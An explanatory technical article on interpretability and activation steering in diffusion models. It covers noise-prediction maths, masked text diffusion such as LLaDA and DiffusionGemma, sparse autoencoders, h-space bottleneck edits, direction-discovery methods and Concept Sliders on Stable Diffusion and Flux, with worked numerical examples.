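# Interpretability and activation steering in diffusion models of images and text

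## How does a diffusion model generate, and what do interpretability tools look at?

A diffusion model is a neural network that generates images or text through repeated refinement. It starts from random noise, or from a row of blanks in place of words. At each step, it predicts the finished result and moves part of the way toward it. Stable Diffusion and Flux generate images this way, and a few companies now sell or give away language models that generate text this way. Most chatbots still use autoregressive models, which write one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, from left to right, without revising earlier tokens.

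Interpretability research studies the numbers inside a network as it runs to work out what the network computes. In activation steering, researchers change those numbers and see how this affects the output. They developed most of the tools for both on autoregressive language models, where each token position goes through the network once. A diffusion model sends every position through the same network a dozen, fifty or even a thousand times, so tools built for a single pass may not work.

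### Removing noise from an image

To make a training example for an image model, the training procedure mixes a clean image with random numbers from a bell curve. In the notation of Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, the noisy version at timestep t is

x_t = √a_t · x_0 + √(1 − a_t) · noise

where x_0 is the clean image and a_t falls from nearly 1 (almost clean) to nearly 0 (almost pure noise) as t grows. Take a single number from the image. If x_0 = 2, the noise is 1 and a_t = 0.25, then x_t = 0.5 · 2 + 0.866 · 1, or about 1.87.

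The network receives 1.87, along with all the other noisy numbers in the image and the timestep, and has to predict the noise. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, got high-quality images out of a very plain version of this: pick a random image, a random timestep out of 1,000 and some random noise, and minimise the squared difference between the true noise and the predicted noise. They also tried having the network predict the clean image, which gave worse samples early in their experiments. The two predictions carry the same information anyway, because the formula above rearranges into

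estimate of x_0 = (x_t − √(1 − a_t) · predicted noise) / √a_t

If the network correctly predicts the noise as 1, the estimate is (1.87 − 0.87) / 0.5 = 2. If it predicts 0.8, the estimate is about 2.35, so an error of 0.2 in the predicted noise becomes an error of 0.35 in the estimated image. The multiplier depends on the noise level and is about ten at a_t = 0.01.

Generation runs the mixing backwards. The sampler, the program that drives the loop, takes the estimate of x_0 and mixes it again with the predicted noise at a slightly higher a. Going from a = 0.25 to a = 0.5 in the example gives 0.707 · 2 + 0.707 · 1, or about 2.12, and the network makes its next prediction from that. Ho and colleagues' sampler also adds new random noise at each step. Song and colleagues showed that the same trained network works without this added noise, and that their sampler could produce good images 10 to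 50 times faster by skipping steps. Without the added noise, the starting noise determines the whole picture. This helps interpretability researchers, who can run the model twice from the same noise, once with an edit to its activations and once without, and attribute any difference between the two pictures to the edit.

### Filling in blanks in a text

A word can't be slightly noisy the way a pixel can, so masked diffusion language models hide words instead. The standard example is LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model trained from scratch in *Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). For each training text, the procedure draws a masking rate t between 0 and 1, masks each token with probability t, and trains the network to predict the masked tokens. *Simple and Effective Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Sahoo, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2024) showed that such an objective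 amounts to a mixture of ordinary fill-in-the-blank losses, like those used to train BERT. BERT-style training masks a fixed share of the tokens, whereas LLaDA trains on everything from one masked token to a fully masked text, so that it can generate text starting from only masked tokens.

Here is how such a model might write an eight-word sentence in four passes, treating each word as one token.

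| After pass | Text |
|---|---|
| Start | ___ ___ ___ ___ ___ ___ ___ ___ |
| 1 | The ___ ___ ___ ___ the ___ ___ |
| 2 | The ___ dog slept ___ the ___ ___ |
| 3 | The ___ dog slept by the ___ door |
| 4 | The old dog slept by the kitchen door |

The table omits most of the network's predictions. In the first pass the network predicts all eight words, and the sampler keeps two and blanks the other six again. In the second pass the network predicts those six again, this time with "The" and "the" as context. When the masking rate drops from t to s, the sampler blanks a share s/t of the new predictions, which here means six of eight, then four of six, then two of four, then none. In principle it should choose them at random, but Nie and colleagues blank the predictions in which the network has the least confidence. *Soft-Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) describes another model, Dream-7B,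 which keeps the predictions with the lowest entropy, where the network puts nearly all its probability on a few words.

The model chooses words in the same pass independently of each other. If the two likeliest endings were "by the kitchen door" and "on the bedroom rug", it could pick "on" for one blank and "door" for another. Filling fewer blanks per pass makes such mismatches rarer but slows generation.

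DiffusionGemma, an open text model from Google DeepMind, starts from random tokens instead of the blanks that some other text models use. Its sampler can replace any of these tokens until a block of 256 is finished.

### The networks, and guidance

Ho and colleagues used a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks the image in stages to a small bottleneck and then expands it again. Skip connections carry information directly from the shrinking half to the expanding half. *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces* (Schaerf, 2025) gives a bottleneck of 64 vectors on an 8-by-8 grid as a rough example, and notes that some information bypasses it through the skip connections. The prompt usually enters by cross-attention, which passes information from the prompt's tokens to the image positions but not back.

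A diffusion transformer cuts the image into patches, treats each patch as a token and runs all the tokens through a stack of identical layers, with no bottleneck. In models such as Flux, the prompt's tokens also go through the stack, and joint attention lets the image and text tokens affect each other. Both kinds of image network commonly work on a compressed version of the image, which a separate decoder turns into pixels at the end.

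Text diffusion uses nearly the same transformer as an ordinary language model. In LLaDA, Nie and colleagues removed the causal mask, which stops a position from reading anything to its right, so every position reads the entire sequence.

Classifier-free guidance is a trick for making the output follow the prompt more closely. At each denoising step the network runs twice, once with the prompt and once without, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

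guided prediction = unprompted + w · (prompted − unprompted)

With w = 1, this is the prompted prediction. If the unprompted prediction for some number is 0.6 and the prompted one is 1.0, then w = 3 gives 1.8, which is well above both. Guidance also affects steering. An edit that shifts both predictions by the same amount keeps its original size, while an edit to the prompted run alone is multiplied by w. A steering strength therefore means little unless we know which runs it was applied to.

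### The tools

An activation is a number, or more often a list of numbers, that part of a network produces for a particular input. Activations depend on the noise and the prompt, unlike the weights, which stay the same from one generation to the next. In a transformer, researchers look most often at the residual stream, a vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. This vector is typically a few thousand numbers long and has the same shape at every depth, so the same method can read or edit it at any layer.

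A probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict a property from an activation, such as whether a sentence is in French. High accuracy shows that the information is present at that point in the network, but not that the network uses it.

A steering vector tests more directly whether the model uses a direction in its activations. One common method averages the activations on texts that have a property, such as being in French, subtracts the average on texts that lack it, and adds a multiple of the result to the residual stream while the model generates text. If the output switches to French, the direction has a causal effect, though it may have other effects that nobody checked for.

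Both methods need someone to name the property in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a separate small network that rewrites an activation x as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *DLM-Scope*, write it as

h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E),  x̂ = W_D h + b_D

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · ‖h‖₁

Here h lists how strongly each feature is present (the ReLU function sets negative values to zero) and x̂ is the activation rebuilt from those features. The first term of the loss penalises reconstruction error, and the second penalises the total strength of the active features. If the squared error is 0.5, two features are active at strengths 3 and 1, and λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.5 + 0.1 × (3 + 1) = 0.9. Dropping the weaker feature lowers the penalty by 0.1, so it reduces the loss only if the squared error grows by less than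 0.1. Many newer SAEs, including the ones Wang and colleagues trained, enforce sparsity by keeping only the K strongest features. The features often match concepts that a person can name, although no term in the loss rewards this. Researchers steer with a feature by adding its dictionary direction to x.

The logit lens takes a residual-stream vector from the middle of the network and feeds it directly to the output layer, skipping the remaining layers. This gives a score for every word in the vocabulary, and repeating it at each layer shows how the prediction develops. The method also works on LLaDA, except that the scores at a blank are for the word that belongs in that blank, whereas in an autoregressive model they are for the next word. Image models have no vocabulary, so the nearest equivalent is probably the estimate of x_0, which turns the prediction at any step into a picture. However,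 this shows how the prediction changes between denoising steps, not between layers.

### What changes when the network runs many times

Ho and colleagues use one set of weights for all 1,000 timesteps and give the network the timestep as an extra input, so the same layer has to handle everything from nearly pure noise to an almost finished image. Schaerf counts a separate latent space for every timestep because the internal states change at each one. Whether or not one accepts that description, a probe or steering vector fitted at one timestep needs testing at the others before it is used there.

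Text models raise a similar problem, because reading activations at a blank is very different from reading them at a filled-in word. When Wang and colleagues applied SAEs to diffusion language models, they masked each training text at a randomly chosen rate, then trained one set of SAEs on activations from the blanks and another on activations from the visible words.

Edits to a diffusion model can also repeat across denoising steps. In an autoregressive model, a steering vector is added once at each position, as the model processes that token. Wang and colleagues added theirs at each of 30 denoising steps, in one model at every position and in another only at the positions still blank. For images, we can use Song and colleagues' step rule to calculate how repeated edits add up. In the earlier example, if an edit raises the predicted noise by 0.1 at every step from a = 0.25 onward and nothing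 else changes, the number's final value is about 0.17 lower. The same edit at only the step from a = 0.25 to a = 0.5 lowers it by about 0.07.

In the basic image sampler and in LLaDA, only the noisy image or the partly filled text passes from one step to the next, so an edit to the activations affects later steps only if it changes that image or text. Suppose that in the first pass over the eight-word sentence, an edit changes the third prediction from "dog" to "cat". If the sampler blanks that position again, the edit has no further effect. If the sampler keeps "cat", the word is permanent, and the network fills all the remaining blanks to fit it. An image model can likewise remove the change as noise in later steps or build on it as part of the picture.

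DiffusionGemma's sampler can replace a token with a random one and predict it again if the network's confidence in that token drops, according to Google's *DiffusionGemma the developer guide*. This corrects errors, as Google says, but it might well be another way to lose a steering edit.

A diffusion model's output is hard to read as it forms because so little of it is settled. In an image, every pixel can change until the last step. In plain masked diffusion, a word stays once the sampler has kept it, as *LLaDA-V* (2025) explains, but halfway through generation half the positions are still blank. In DiffusionGemma, even words that look finished can change until the block ends, and are fixed after that.

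### Where these models stand at the end of 2026

Transformers have replaced U-Nets in several leading families of image generation models. Stable Diffusion 1.4 and XL use U-Nets, while Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux use transformers. The newer models have no bottleneck, so findings about the bottleneck in the older ones do not automatically apply to them.

The main appeal of diffusion language models is speed. Google released DiffusionGemma with open weights on 10 June 2026, after converting it from Gemma 4, an autoregressive model with about 25 billion parameters. Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) reports that it generates 1,479 tokens per second when serving a single request on one Nvidia H100 chip, compared with 303 for Gemma 4 using multi-token prediction, which speeds up autoregressive generation. DiffusionGemma typically generates a block of 256 tokens in about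 12 denoising steps. Its advantage in total output disappears at around 32 simultaneous requests, and the conversion lowers quality. DiffusionGemma scores 73.2% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 82.3% for Gemma 4, and 69.1% on the 2026 AIME mathematics competition, compared with 88.3%.

Mercury 3 is a commercial model that Inception released on 19 October 2026. Inception's *Diffusion at Scale* reports that it generates 1,068 tokens per second and is more than 40 times the size of the first Mercury. By the company's figures, it beats GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, the fast and cheap models of OpenAI and Anthropic, across a range of benchmarks while running four to eight times faster. Inception sells access through an API that returns text but not activations, so outside researchers who want to look inside a diffusion language model have to use open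 models such as DiffusionGemma, LLaDA and Dream.

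## Does the U-Net bottleneck hold directions that change what an image means?

The bottleneck of a U-Net trained on faces does hold directions that change what an image means. Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022), in *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space*, added a vector to the bottleneck activations while the model redrew photographs, which made the people in them smile without changing the model's weights. Other vectors made people look younger or angrier, or turned them into Pixar characters, even though the model had trained only on photographs of faces. The paper calls the bottleneck activations, taken over all timesteps, h-space. The evidence is weaker for general text-to-image models, and the newest image models have no bottleneck.

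Researchers had already edited pictures this way in generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older kind of image generator that turns one short vector, often 512 numbers, into a picture in a single pass. Adding the right direction to that vector makes a face in the picture smile. The closest equivalent in a diffusion model is the starting noise, but changing it tends to distort the picture or change the wrong thing, so Kwon and colleagues looked inside the network for a better place to make edits.

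Their face model makes 256-by-256 images. *CASL* (2026), which uses their method as a baseline, describes a U-Net of this kind with six resolutions and 128 channels at full resolution, rising to 512. The resolution halves five times, from 256 to 8, so the bottleneck holds 512 × 8 × 8 = 32,768 numbers, a sixth of the 196,608 in the image. But the network produces a new set at every timestep, or nearly 33 million numbers over 1,000 timesteps, so h-space as a whole isn't a compact summary of the image the way a GAN's vector is.

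Kwon and colleagues also tried editing the other layers. Edits to layers before the bottleneck mostly had no visible effect, and edits to layers well after it caused severe artefacts. Edits to the two layers next to the bottleneck worked but were hard to tune.

### Finding the smile

To find the vector, Kwon and colleagues used CLIP, a separate model that turns images and captions into vectors that can be compared with each other. They subtracted CLIP's vector for "face" from its vector for "smiling face" to get a text difference ΔT. They then subtracted CLIP's vector for the original picture from its vector for the edited one to get an image difference ΔI. The loss is

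loss = λ₁ · (1 − cos(ΔI, ΔT)) + λ₂ · |P_edited − P_original|

where P is the network's current estimate of the clean image. The first term is zero when the picture has changed in the same direction as the caption. The second penalises any change at all, which discourages the edit from replacing the person along with the expression.

They trained a small two-layer network that takes the bottleneck activations and the timestep and outputs the vector to add, written Δh. They chose this over fitting a separate vector for each timestep, which was slow and sensitive to the learning rate. Training the network took about 20 minutes on three consumer graphics cards, with 1,000 images.

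### Why the edit enters only one term

Adding Δh at the bottleneck changes the noise that the U-Net predicts, which the sampler uses twice in each step. With a for the current noise level, a′ for the next one and ε for the predicted noise, the step is

next x = √a′ · P + √(1 − a′) · ε,  where P = (x − √(1 − a) · ε) / √a

Suppose an edit changes ε to ε + Δ. The first term falls by √a′ · √(1 − a) / √a · Δ and the second rises by √(1 − a′) · Δ. In a sampler with many small steps, a′ is almost the same as a, so both amounts are close to √(1 − a) · Δ and nearly cancel. If we write a′ = a / (1 − β), where β is the small share of noise that one training step adds, what remains is

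(√(1 − a − β) − √(1 − a)) / √(1 − β) · Δ

which shrinks to zero with β.

Kwon and colleagues therefore put the edited prediction into P and leave the original prediction in the second term, which they call the asymmetric reverse process, or Asyrp. For example, take one number in the image at a = 0.04, which is around timestep 560 of 1,000 on the noise schedule in *CASL*. If the clean value is 2 and the noise is 1, then x = 0.2 · 2 + 0.98 · 1, or about 1.38. One small step takes a to about 0.0405, and without an edit the next value is 1.3820. Now suppose an edit lowers the predicted noise from 1 to 0.95, which raises P, the estimate of the clean value, from 2 to 2.24. If the edit enters both terms, the next value is 1.3824. If it enters only P, the next value is 1.4313, a change about 150 times as large.

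Kwon and colleagues' proof covers only one step, so it doesn't establish their conclusion that a symmetric shift can't change the final picture. Small remainders from each step can add up over hundreds of steps. In the previous section's example, the constant shift changes the final value by the same amount however small the steps are. Kwon and colleagues demonstrated their claim with random noise, which is unlikely to build up because it has no consistent direction. Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, found that bottleneck edits also work with the ordinary sampler, so the asymmetry seems to make the edits much stronger without being necessary for them.

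### One edit from start to finish

To add a smile to a real photograph, the procedure first runs the noise-free sampler backwards to find the starting noise that would reproduce the photograph. It then generates the picture again in three phases.

From timestep 1,000 to 513, the procedure predicts the noise twice at each step, once with Δh added to the 512 × 8 × 8 bottleneck activations and once without. It uses the edited prediction in P and the plain one in the other term. From 513 to 167, the model runs normally. From 167 to 0, the sampler adds a little random noise at each step, which sharpens fine detail that the noise-free sampler leaves slightly grainy.

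The first phase ends early because the model forms the overall content of a picture before its details. Kwon and colleagues stop editing once the estimate of the clean image is close enough to the original by a standard measure of visual similarity. Bigger changes need a longer editing phase. The Pixar edit runs to timestep 446, and an edit that imitates a Frida Kahlo self-portrait runs to 321.

The strength of Δh also has to match the number of steps. Kwon and colleagues trained with 40 steps and generated with 1,000, so they multiplied each Δh by 40/1,000 to keep the total the same. The three-phase procedure is still in use, for example in *GeoNaviDiff* (2026).

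### The properties of h-space

Kwon and colleagues claim that h-space behaves much like the input space of a GAN. They tested each part of this claim on faces.

| Claim | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A direction works on different images | Fit a smile vector on one face and add it to others | The others smile too |
| Strength scales | Multiply the smile vector by various amounts, including negative ones | The expression changes gradually, even in the negative direction, which training never used |
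| Directions add up | Combine the vectors for "young", "sad" and "Neanderthal" | The pictures show the combined changes |
| Edits preserve quality | Add a random vector as long as the smile vector | The pictures stay realistic and change only slightly |
| A direction works across timesteps | Replace the separate vectors with one average vector | The pictures are nearly the same, with slight differences in details such as hair |

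The first and fourth tests also compared shifts in the bottleneck with shifts made directly to the predicted noise. A noise shift fitted on one face distorted other faces, and random noise shifts ruined the pictures. This is good evidence that the bottleneck is a better place to edit than the output.

Most of these results are sample pictures, supported by few measurements. The last claim is only roughly true, because the distance between the separate vectors and their average grows as generation proceeds, and the average works less well for styles that the training data lacked. If random vectors at the bottleneck produce realistic faces, as in the quality test, and random vectors three times as long produce realistic faces with varied changes, then a realistic result doesn't show that a direction has any particular meaning.

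In one user study, Kwon and colleagues asked 80 people to compare their edits with those of DiffusionCLIP, which retrains the whole model for each attribute. Participants preferred the bottleneck edits overall in 95% of comparisons for smiling and sad faces, 77% for churches, and 63% for faces turned into Pixar characters or Neanderthals. DiffusionCLIP had no official versions for smiling and sad faces, so Kwon and colleagues trained their own, and the 95% depends partly on how well they did this. DiffusionCLIP preserved the layout of the face better, especially in the Pixar edits, where it scored 90% on a measure of layout preservation and the bottleneck edits scored 77%. Kwon and colleagues argue that a Pixar face should have a different shape.

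### Finding directions without a caption

A CLIP loss finds directions only for attributes that someone thinks to describe, and the results depend on how CLIP represents an attribute such as a smile. Haas and colleagues tried several alternatives. In the simplest, they applied the averaging method for steering vectors to the bottleneck activations of faces labelled as having or lacking an attribute.

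Haas and colleagues also applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to the bottleneck activations from many generated pictures. The method needs no labels, but someone has to inspect the results to work out what each direction does. Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Semantic Latent Directions in Diffusion Models*, got much worse results from principal components. The directions they found changed expression, rotation and age to some extent, but with severe distortion or several attributes changing together. Park and colleagues were comparing principal components with their own method, so they had less reason to tune the principal components. Even so, a direction of high variance won't necessarily have a clear meaning.

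Two other methods use a Jacobian, a matrix that records how much each output of a function changes when each input changes slightly. Haas and colleagues took the Jacobian from the bottleneck to the predicted noise. Its leading singular vectors are the bottleneck directions that change the prediction most for a given picture at a given timestep. Park and colleagues used the Jacobian of the other half of the network, from the noisy image x to the bottleneck h, to look for the small changes to x that move h the most.

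The second approach uses what geometers call a pullback metric. Ordinary distance between two noisy images says little about whether they will become similar pictures, because most of it is noise. So Park and colleagues measure a small change v to the noisy image by how far it moves the bottleneck activations:

length of v = ‖J v‖, where J is the Jacobian from x to h

Suppose an image had two numbers, and J multiplied the first by 3 and the second by 0.5. J would turn a change of 1 in the first number into a change of length 3, and a change of 1 in the second into a change of length 0.5, so the method would pick the first as its leading direction. For the 256-pixel face model, J would have more than six billion entries, so Park and colleagues approximate its leading directions without computing the whole matrix. They then edit the noisy image itself. In the later version of their work, *Understanding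 the Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (Park, Kwon and colleagues, 2023), they do this at only one timestep.

Each of these directions is found for one image at one timestep, and it transfers to other images only early in generation. Park and colleagues found that a direction taken from one face at the first timestep, when the image is pure noise, made the same change in another face. After 40% of the timesteps, the transferred edits were unsatisfactory. The leading directions of 15 samples also grew further apart as generation went on. The early directions, which transfer best, changed coarse attributes such as age or an animal's species, while later ones changed details such as facial expression.

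Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models*, trained a network to propose a fixed number of directions. In each round, they picked a direction and a strength at random, generated a picture with and without the edit, and had a second network guess the direction and strength from the two pictures. This rewards directions that are easy to tell apart, even if the edits ruin the picture. In an early version, the network learned to turn every handwritten digit into the same meaningless pattern. A penalty on pixel changes did not stop this, so Zhang and colleagues added a third network that learned to distinguish edited pictures from unedited ones, which pushed the edits to stay realistic. Researchers have since trained sparse autoencoders on U-Nets.

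### How much depends on faces

CelebA-HQ, the standard face dataset, contains photographs aligned so that the eyes and mouth are in about the same place in each. Cells of the 8-by-8 bottleneck grid correspond roughly to regions of the picture, so a vector added to the same cells affects the mouth in every photograph. This may largely explain why one direction works on all of them. A vector that added a smile at the bottom of the grid would presumably fail on a photograph of a crowd.

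Results on other data fit this explanation. Kwon and colleagues also edited images of dogs, churches, bedrooms and painted portraits, but each model had learned only one kind of picture. Haas and colleagues found the directions in church and bedroom models harder to interpret than those in face models. Park and colleagues found that the leading directions stayed similar across timesteps in a model trained on aligned faces, but not in one trained on ImageNet, a varied collection of photographs. More recent work is often on faces too, such as *FLUID* (2025), which edits h-space to disguise a person's identity.

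Even on faces, a direction may change more than its label suggests. Park and colleagues found one that added a beard and turned women into men, and their first version has a similar case in which long hair turned a man into a woman. They blame the training data, which has few bearded women or long-haired men. Haas and colleagues can remove some of this by projection. If u is a direction of length 1 for the unwanted attribute, they replace the direction v with

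v − (v · u) u

For example, if v = (3, 1) and u = (0, 1), the result is (3, 0), which has no component along u. But this removes only the side effects that someone has noticed and found a direction for.

Bottleneck edits also have a narrow range. Kwon and colleagues report that the edits seldom change a picture's overall style or the objects around its main subject.

### Information that goes around the bottleneck

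Copying the bottleneck activations from one image's generation into another's shows how much the skip connections matter. Haas and colleagues found that, in models trained on a single kind of image, this changes the high-level content but leaves the background and general structure alone.

The same test gave a very different result in Stable Diffusion. In *Training-Free Style and Content Transfer by Leveraging U-Net Skip Connections*, Schaerf, Alfarano and colleagues (2025) found that swapping the bottleneck activations had an "almost imperceptible effect". When they instead swapped the skip connections from the third of the four shrinking blocks, the layout of one picture moved into the other. In one example, the outline of an elephant and the savannah behind it replaced the content of a zebra picture, while the zebra's stripes and colours remained.

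This shows that the bottleneck carries little of what distinguishes one Stable Diffusion picture from another. It doesn't rule out a bottleneck direction that works, because a fitted vector can push the activations further than a swap between two ordinary pictures does. The prompt also still enters through cross-attention in other layers, and might override whatever the swap changed.

Direct searches for directions also had mixed results. Kwon and colleagues left Stable Diffusion as an open question. Park and colleagues found fewer directions in Stable Diffusion than in face models, and some changed the picture abruptly as their strength increased. Each prompt needed its own directions, though one that zoomed out worked on several pictures from the same prompt. But *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026) reports that the bottleneck activations for different artists form separate clusters at every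 noise level tested, and uses them to steer a text-to-image model toward an artist's style. The clusters show that the bottleneck contains information about style, but not that it contains most of it.

Schaerf objects to treating the bottleneck as the model's latent space. A GAN's latent vector determines nearly everything about the picture, but no single layer did so in the diffusion models that Schaerf examined. Different layers were responsible for structure, content and surface detail. The most important layers were late in the shrinking half of the U-Net in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2, at the bottleneck and just after it in Stable Diffusion XL, and entirely in the expanding half in Kandinsky. The bottleneck can therefore matter a great deal in one U-Net and hardly at all in another. It can still be a useful place to steer from, but anyone who reads only the bottleneck could miss much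 of what will appear in the picture.

### No equivalent place in a transformer

A diffusion transformer doesn't compress the picture into a small grid. In *Latent Space Editing in Transformer-Based Flow Matching*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tried editing the middle layer of a transformer called U-ViT as a substitute for the bottleneck. The edits produced poor pictures or changes unrelated to the original. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the lack of compression. That is plausible, but they also trained the model by flow matching, a method related to noise prediction, so compression wasn't the only difference from earlier work.

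They had more success at the beginning of the network, where adding the difference between average activations could give a face a smile or change its apparent gender. In a 100-step sampler, edits during the first 5 or 10 steps did too little, edits during the first 30 to 50 worked, and edits at all 100 lost the original picture. Spreading 20 edits evenly over the run also failed. So directions that change meaning don't seem to require a bottleneck, but this evidence again comes from aligned faces.

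Flux's joint attention changes the prompt's representation along with the image's. *FluxSpace* (2024) gives this as the reason that editing methods for earlier diffusion models do not transfer directly to Flux. Concept Sliders make a small change to the weights instead of editing the activations.

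## Can an attribute be adjusted without using the bottleneck?

Researchers can make a face older or a street scene more cyberpunk without using the bottleneck, either by slightly changing the network's weights or by shifting its activations in many layers at once. Both approaches work on U-Nets and on transformers such as Flux. The weight changes, known as Concept Sliders, are popular with artists but reveal little about how the model works. The main activation method, activation transport, is useful here because it has been tested on both language and image models.

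### A slider for age

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Sliders*, built their sliders from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap way to retrain a network. LoRA leaves a weight matrix W₀ as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + α · B A

If a layer has 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, W₀ holds a million numbers. A rank-4 change uses a 1,000 × 4 matrix B and a 4 × 1,000 matrix A, which hold 8,000 numbers in total. The multiplier α is the slider. Setting it to zero leaves the model unchanged, larger values strengthen the effect, and negative values reverse it.

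A text slider needs no photographs for training. The original model predicts the noise in the same noisy image under three prompts, such as "person", "old person" and "young person", and the adapted model has to match this target when the prompt is only "person":

target = ε(person) + η · (ε(old person) − ε(young person))

Suppose the three predictions for one number are 0.50, 0.56 and 0.48, and η = 2. The target is 0.50 + 2 · (0.56 − 0.48) = 0.66. The formula resembles classifier-free guidance, but training builds the shift into the weights, so generation needs no extra runs of the network.

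The difference between "old person" and "young person" can include more than age. If the model tends to draw old people as white, the slider will change race too. Gandikota and colleagues therefore add up the differences over a list of attributes p that should stay the same:

target = ε(person) + η · Σ_p [ε(old person, p) − ε(young person, p)]

When p is "Asian", both prompts describe an Asian person, so most of the effect of race should cancel.

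The slider stays off for the first steps of generation so that the original model sets the layout. Turning it on between timesteps 850 and 750 of 1,000 gave the best balance between a strong edit and an intact picture.

They compared sliders on Stable Diffusion XL with Prompt-to-Prompt, which edits a picture by manipulating cross-attention, and with a method of their own, which adds guidance from a second prompt partway through generation. In each cell below, the first number is the increase in CLIP score, which measures how well the picture matches the requested edit (higher is better). The second is the LPIPS distance, which measures how much the picture changed overall (lower is better).

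| Edit | Concept Slider | Prompt-to-Prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 3.93 / 0.06 | 1.10 / 0.15 | 3.14 / 0.13 |
| Hair | 5.59 / 0.10 | 3.45 / 0.15 | 5.14 / 0.15 |
| Sky | 1.56 / 0.13 | 0.43 / 0.15 | 1.55 / 0.14 |
| Rust | 7.60 / 0.09 | 7.67 / 0.25 | 6.67 / 0.18 |

The slider is clearly better than the second prompt for age but barely better for the sky. The table covers only one slider strength, and a different strength would change both numbers.

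Removing the list of preserved attributes raised the share of pictures in which the age slider changed race or gender from 10% to about 36%. Removing the low-rank limit instead raised it to 19%.

Sliders can also fix faults. Raters judged that 62% of 150 ordinary Stable Diffusion XL pictures had distorted hands, compared with 22% of 150 made with a "fix hands" slider. In 80% of pairs, most raters found the picture made with a general "repair" slider more realistic. But moving that slider the opposite way improved FID, a standard automatic measure of image quality, so automatic scores for sliders call for some caution.

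For attributes that are hard to put into words, Gandikota and colleagues trained sliders on pairs of pictures instead. The model learns to remove noise from the "before" picture with the slider set to a negative value and from the "after" picture with it set to a positive one. A slider trained this way increased the average eye area to 2.75 times its original size.

To combine sliders, one adds their weight changes, each scaled by its own α. Gandikota and colleagues show pictures made with up to 50 sliders at once. The sliders' effects on the picture do not necessarily add up, because the layers are not linear. *SliderEdit++* (2026), a method for editing by written instruction, still lists independence between controls as something existing sliders need to improve.

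### Why a weight edit is weaker evidence

A steering vector adds the same shift to every activation it is applied to, whereas a weight change adds a shift that depends on the layer's input. In the simplest case, rank 1, B is a single column b and A is a single row a, so an input z gets the extra output α · (a · z) · b. Take b = (1, 0), a = (0, 2) and α = 1. The input (3, 1) gets a shift of (2, 0), while (3, −0.5) gets (−1, 0), in the opposite direction. A steering vector of (1, 0) would shift both by (1, 0). *Why Steering Works* (2026) describes the same difference using a layer's formula, Wz + b, in which LoRA changes the matrix W and steering changes only the constant b.

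Concept Sliders are more useful for controlling a model than for understanding it. Gandikota and colleagues call them interpretable, and they are in the sense that a user can tell what each one does. But training an age slider means searching for any small weight change that makes faces older. This doesn't show where the original network represented age, or whether the slider uses that representation or a new one.

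Still, a weight change may mostly trigger abilities the network already has. Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026), in *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, tested this on six image models that other groups had improved by reinforcement learning, for example to draw legible text. They froze each original model and added fixed vectors to the outputs of its blocks, using the same vectors for every prompt and token. When they fitted the vectors to match the improved model's predictions, the original model recovered 90% to 96% of the improvement. Averaging the difference in activations, the usual method for making a steering vector, recovered only 12% to 79%.

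The vectors worked less well when training had taught a model something new. For six fictional people whom the original model couldn't draw, the vectors recovered 68% to 83% of the gain in likeness, and a LoRA of the same size recovered more. An age slider is probably closer to the first case, since the original model can already draw old people, but none of Meral and colleagues' improved models was a slider.

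### Finding sliders without naming them

Concept Sliders need someone to think of the attribute. Gandikota, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SliderSpace*, start from a single prompt, such as "picture of a monster". They generate about 5,000 pictures, convert them to CLIP vectors and apply principal component analysis. They then train one LoRA per principal component v with the loss

loss = 1 − cos(change in CLIP vector, v)

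This loss is close to the one Kwon and colleagues used for h-space, but it uses a principal component instead of the difference between two captions. Finding 64 sliders takes under two hours on one A100 chip. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then names each slider from pictures of its effect.

In a test, ten of these sliders covered the styles of known artists about as well as 64 Concept Sliders, as measured by FID. The method also restored variety to a fast four-step version of Stable Diffusion XL, which tends to produce nearly the same image each time for a given prompt. The fast version's FID improved from 15.52 to 12.12, close to the slower original's 11.72.

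Gandikota and colleagues describe this as decomposing the model's knowledge. However, the principal components come from CLIP embeddings of the finished pictures, not from the diffusion model's activations. A variation that CLIP doesn't capture won't get a slider, and they acknowledge that this could leave out culturally specific styles. The components are orthogonal in CLIP's embedding space, but how closely a trained slider matches its component depends on the training loss. The method is useful for describing what the model draws, but it reveals little about how the model draws it.

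### Sliders on Flux

SliderSpace also works on Flux, and much of the slider research since then has used Flux or its image-editing version, Kontext. *FreeSliders* (2025) proposes judging any slider by its range, its smoothness and how well it preserves everything else. Ekin and Gandelsman (2026) compared several methods in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* and found that these goals conflict.

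Their own method needs no training. It makes a steering vector from the text encoder's outputs for words such as "smiling" and "frowning", and adds it to the relevant words of the prompt. On FLUX.1-dev it scored 0.38 for edit success, slightly above Concept Sliders at 0.36 and well above FluxSpace at 0.15. FluxSpace had the smoothest transitions but often barely changed the picture. *SliderEdit*, which trains LoRAs for written editing instructions, scored 0.75 and had the least smooth transitions of these methods, but its score is hard to compare with the others because it used a different base model, Kontext.

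A simple vector in the text encoder does surprisingly well, matching a trained weight change, although Ekin and Gandelsman chose the tests and invented the smoothness measure. Their method also fails where the model does. For example, they could not steer from five fingers to six, because the model drew five even when the prompt asked for six.

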